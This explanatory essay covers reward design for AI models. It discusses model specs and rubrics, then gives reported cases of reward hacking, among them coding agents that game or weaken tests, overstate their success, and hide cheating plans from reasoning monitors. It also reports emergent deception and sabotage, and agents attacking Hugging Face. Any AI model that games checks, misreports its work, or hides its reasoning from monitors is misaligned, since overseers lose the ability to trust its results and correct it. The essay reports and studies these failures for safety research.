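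A model specification is a long document that covers a model's behaviour in general. OpenAI's staff interpret its Model Spec when they choose training data and rewards, and its expert testers use it when they judge a new model. Users also help to interpret it, because OpenAI says it teaches models to apply the principles partly through users' thumbs ratings. In the GPT-4o case, the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but users' ratings favoured it. The document didn't prevent the failure, but it let people inside and outside the company call the behaviour a fault instead of a matter of taste. OpenAI concluded that it also needed to test whether models met its stated goals.

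Rule-based rewards divide a policy into narrow questions. For a reply to someone in distress, these might be whether it shows sympathy, whether it mentions where to get help, and whether it lectures the person. A grading model answers each question, and a formula turns the answers into a reward. People interpret the policy when they write the questions, so the reward depends less on the grading model's own interpretation. It is also easier to check whether the grading model can recognise a lecture than whether it can assess harm.

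Developers can also train a model to reason over the policy. The model learns the text, works out which parts apply to a request, and then answers, and another model, given the policy, scores the result. Because the model in training also interprets the policy, it could in principle apply a rule to a case that no rater saw. OpenAI published versions of both methods in 2024 and reported a better balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The company was testing its own methods, and the tests concerned rules about which requests to refuse, which are easier to write than a rule against flattery.

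Rubrics are more specific still. An expert lists criteria for one question and assigns points to each, and a language model checks which ones an answer meets. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might give 5 points for advising urgent care and subtract 4 for a confident diagnosis. Rubrics add expertise that ordinary raters lack. But an answer can gain points by mentioning everything that might be on the list, and it loses none for a fault the expert didn't think of. Researchers have reported gains from training on rubrics, but often on benchmarks that also use rubrics, which can't reveal a fault that the training and benchmark rubrics share.

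### Whether the rule is still a proxy

One argument is that written rules don't change the basic problem. A neural network still has to score each answer against a rule such as "do not flatter the user". It learned how to do this from data, so it will misjudge some answers, and training may exploit those errors. On this view, a written rule interpreted by a neural network is still a reward model, though a better documented one. Dalrymple and colleagues' scale likewise puts such rules only one level above human judges.

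A reward can favour behaviour that the written description does not ask for, as one harmless case shows. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, whose description asked for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness, and OpenAI rewarded the model for adopting it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problems. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times the rate in all other responses.

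The description never mentioned goblins, so nobody could have found the fault by reading it. The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As mentions of goblins increased under that personality, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI had also reused some of the model's answers as training data for later models. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but still tended to mention goblins, because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data.

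A written rule gives people something to compare the scores with. If a judge applying a rule against flattery gives a flattering answer 9 out of 10, anyone can cite the rule to show that the score is wrong. But a reward model fitted to raters' choices may give the same score because it accurately reproduces their preferences. A designer can also change one sentence of the rule without collecting thousands of new comparisons, or give the same rule to a second judge and examine the answers on which the two disagree.

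Both points seem right, but they concern different stages. A written rule makes a bad score much easier to recognise and correct once someone has found it. It doesn't reduce the pressure training puts on the judge, and two judges with similar training may miss the same errors. Narrow questions probably help more than general ones because a judge has fewer ways to misread them. The designer should still treat the judge's score like any other learned reward and have people check the highest-scoring answers against the written rules.

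### Agents that cheat on automated tests

For coding agents, developers can often use a program instead of a neural network as the judge. The program runs the agent's code against a set of tests, and the reward depends on whether the code passes. But the tests are also a proxy for the intended objective, which is code that works, and an agent can pass them by finding the expected answers or interfering with the tests.

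Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reviews the evidence for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that has long warned of catastrophic risks from AI. In June 2025, the independent evaluator METR reported that recent models were reward hacking, and it tried adding instructions to stop them:

| Instruction | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original prompt only | 80% |
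| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| An explanation that the work would help Alzheimer's research, with a request to avoid shortcuts | 70% |

Every figure is a multiple of 5, which suggests few attempts, so the differences between the rows may mean little. But none of the instructions came close to solving the problem. Rogero also cites later findings that agents sometimes refer to an instruction in their written reasoning and then ignore it. A model can therefore understand a rule well enough to repeat it and still do what training has rewarded.

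### Effects beyond the test

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study suggesting that learning to cheat on coding tests can change how a model behaves in other situations. The researchers gave models information about possible cheats, either in the prompt or in training documents, and then trained them on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. Rogero reports that models that learned to cheat also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research.

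RLHF removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a designer who tested the model only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved. "Inoculation prompting", in which the developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, worked better. The model still learns to cheat, but it is following instructions when it does, and the cheating seems less likely to lead to other misbehaviour. Researchers don't fully understand why this works. Later work has found gaps in the protection it gives, and Anthropic's researchers recommend it only alongside other safeguards.

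Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the study with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four models on programming problems with tests that they had deliberately made vulnerable to cheating. When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four learned to use them under most settings. When the models knew about the cheats only from documents, two learned to use them.

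The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the runs where models learned to cheat from documents, the overall misalignment score ranged from 5.7 to 12.8 percent. Most of the increase came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate reached 65 percent in one run. For two of the models, reading the documents raised the score before any reinforcement learning, so cheating can't be the whole explanation. Golechha and colleagues used smaller models and different training, and suggest larger models might show a stronger effect. For now, it seems safer to say that learning to cheat can cause wider misbehaviour than to say that it usually does.

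They also found that a model still learned to cheat when it was penalised for moving away from its starting point, a penalty designers use to limit reward hacking. The model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was solving the problem honestly, which made the cheating harder to see. Anthropic's paper had not described this effect.

### Newer models

Reward hacking has persisted as models have improved. According to Rogero's review, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of one set of coding tasks, including by trying to obtain the grading criteria. In June 2026, the coding company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard benchmark, and judged that 63 percent of the successes came from retrieving a known solution. METR reported the same month that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other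 public model it had tested on the same system, so often that METR did not treat the results as a reliable measure of the model's ability.

These percentages aren't comparable with one another because they come from different tasks, some of which make cheating unusually easy, and use different definitions of cheating. Looking up a published solution, which a programmer at work might be praised for, is much less serious than disabling a test. The percentages also describe behaviour under evaluation. The research group Transluce instead looked at records of real coding sessions, and found agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2 percent of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case, which is a far lower rate, but agents work through a very large number of sessions.

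OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's o3 model beliefs about what users and developers wanted and about what the grader rewarded, then observed which it followed when the two conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training went on. It could represent both the intended objective and the grader's proxy for it, but tended to follow the proxy.

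It remains unclear whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor and the ImpossibleBench benchmark both found that they generally do, but the exception was OpenAI's GPT models for Cursor and Claude for ImpossibleBench. SpecBench found the opposite, as described earlier. Rogero is more confident that capable models cheat in more elaborate ways. In July 2026, OpenAI agents spent several days hacking the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 agents took part, aiming to get past an evaluation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

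### Making cheating harder

Developers of the Qwen models blocked some of the ways their agents could look up answers online, and the agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Closing one loophole may therefore train an agent to look for the next, as happened with the Blocker in Road Runner. Even so, most researchers agree that better tests reduce reward hacking.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and when they cheat, this reasoning often reveals the plan. In a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, 72 percent of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, often one that presented the cheat as legitimate problem-solving. A second model can monitor the reasoning and alert a person. However, OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that if training also subtracts reward whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat, models can learn to hide their plans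 while continuing to cheat. A developer who wants to keep reading honest reasoning has to leave the monitor out of the reward and use its alerts to repair the tests.
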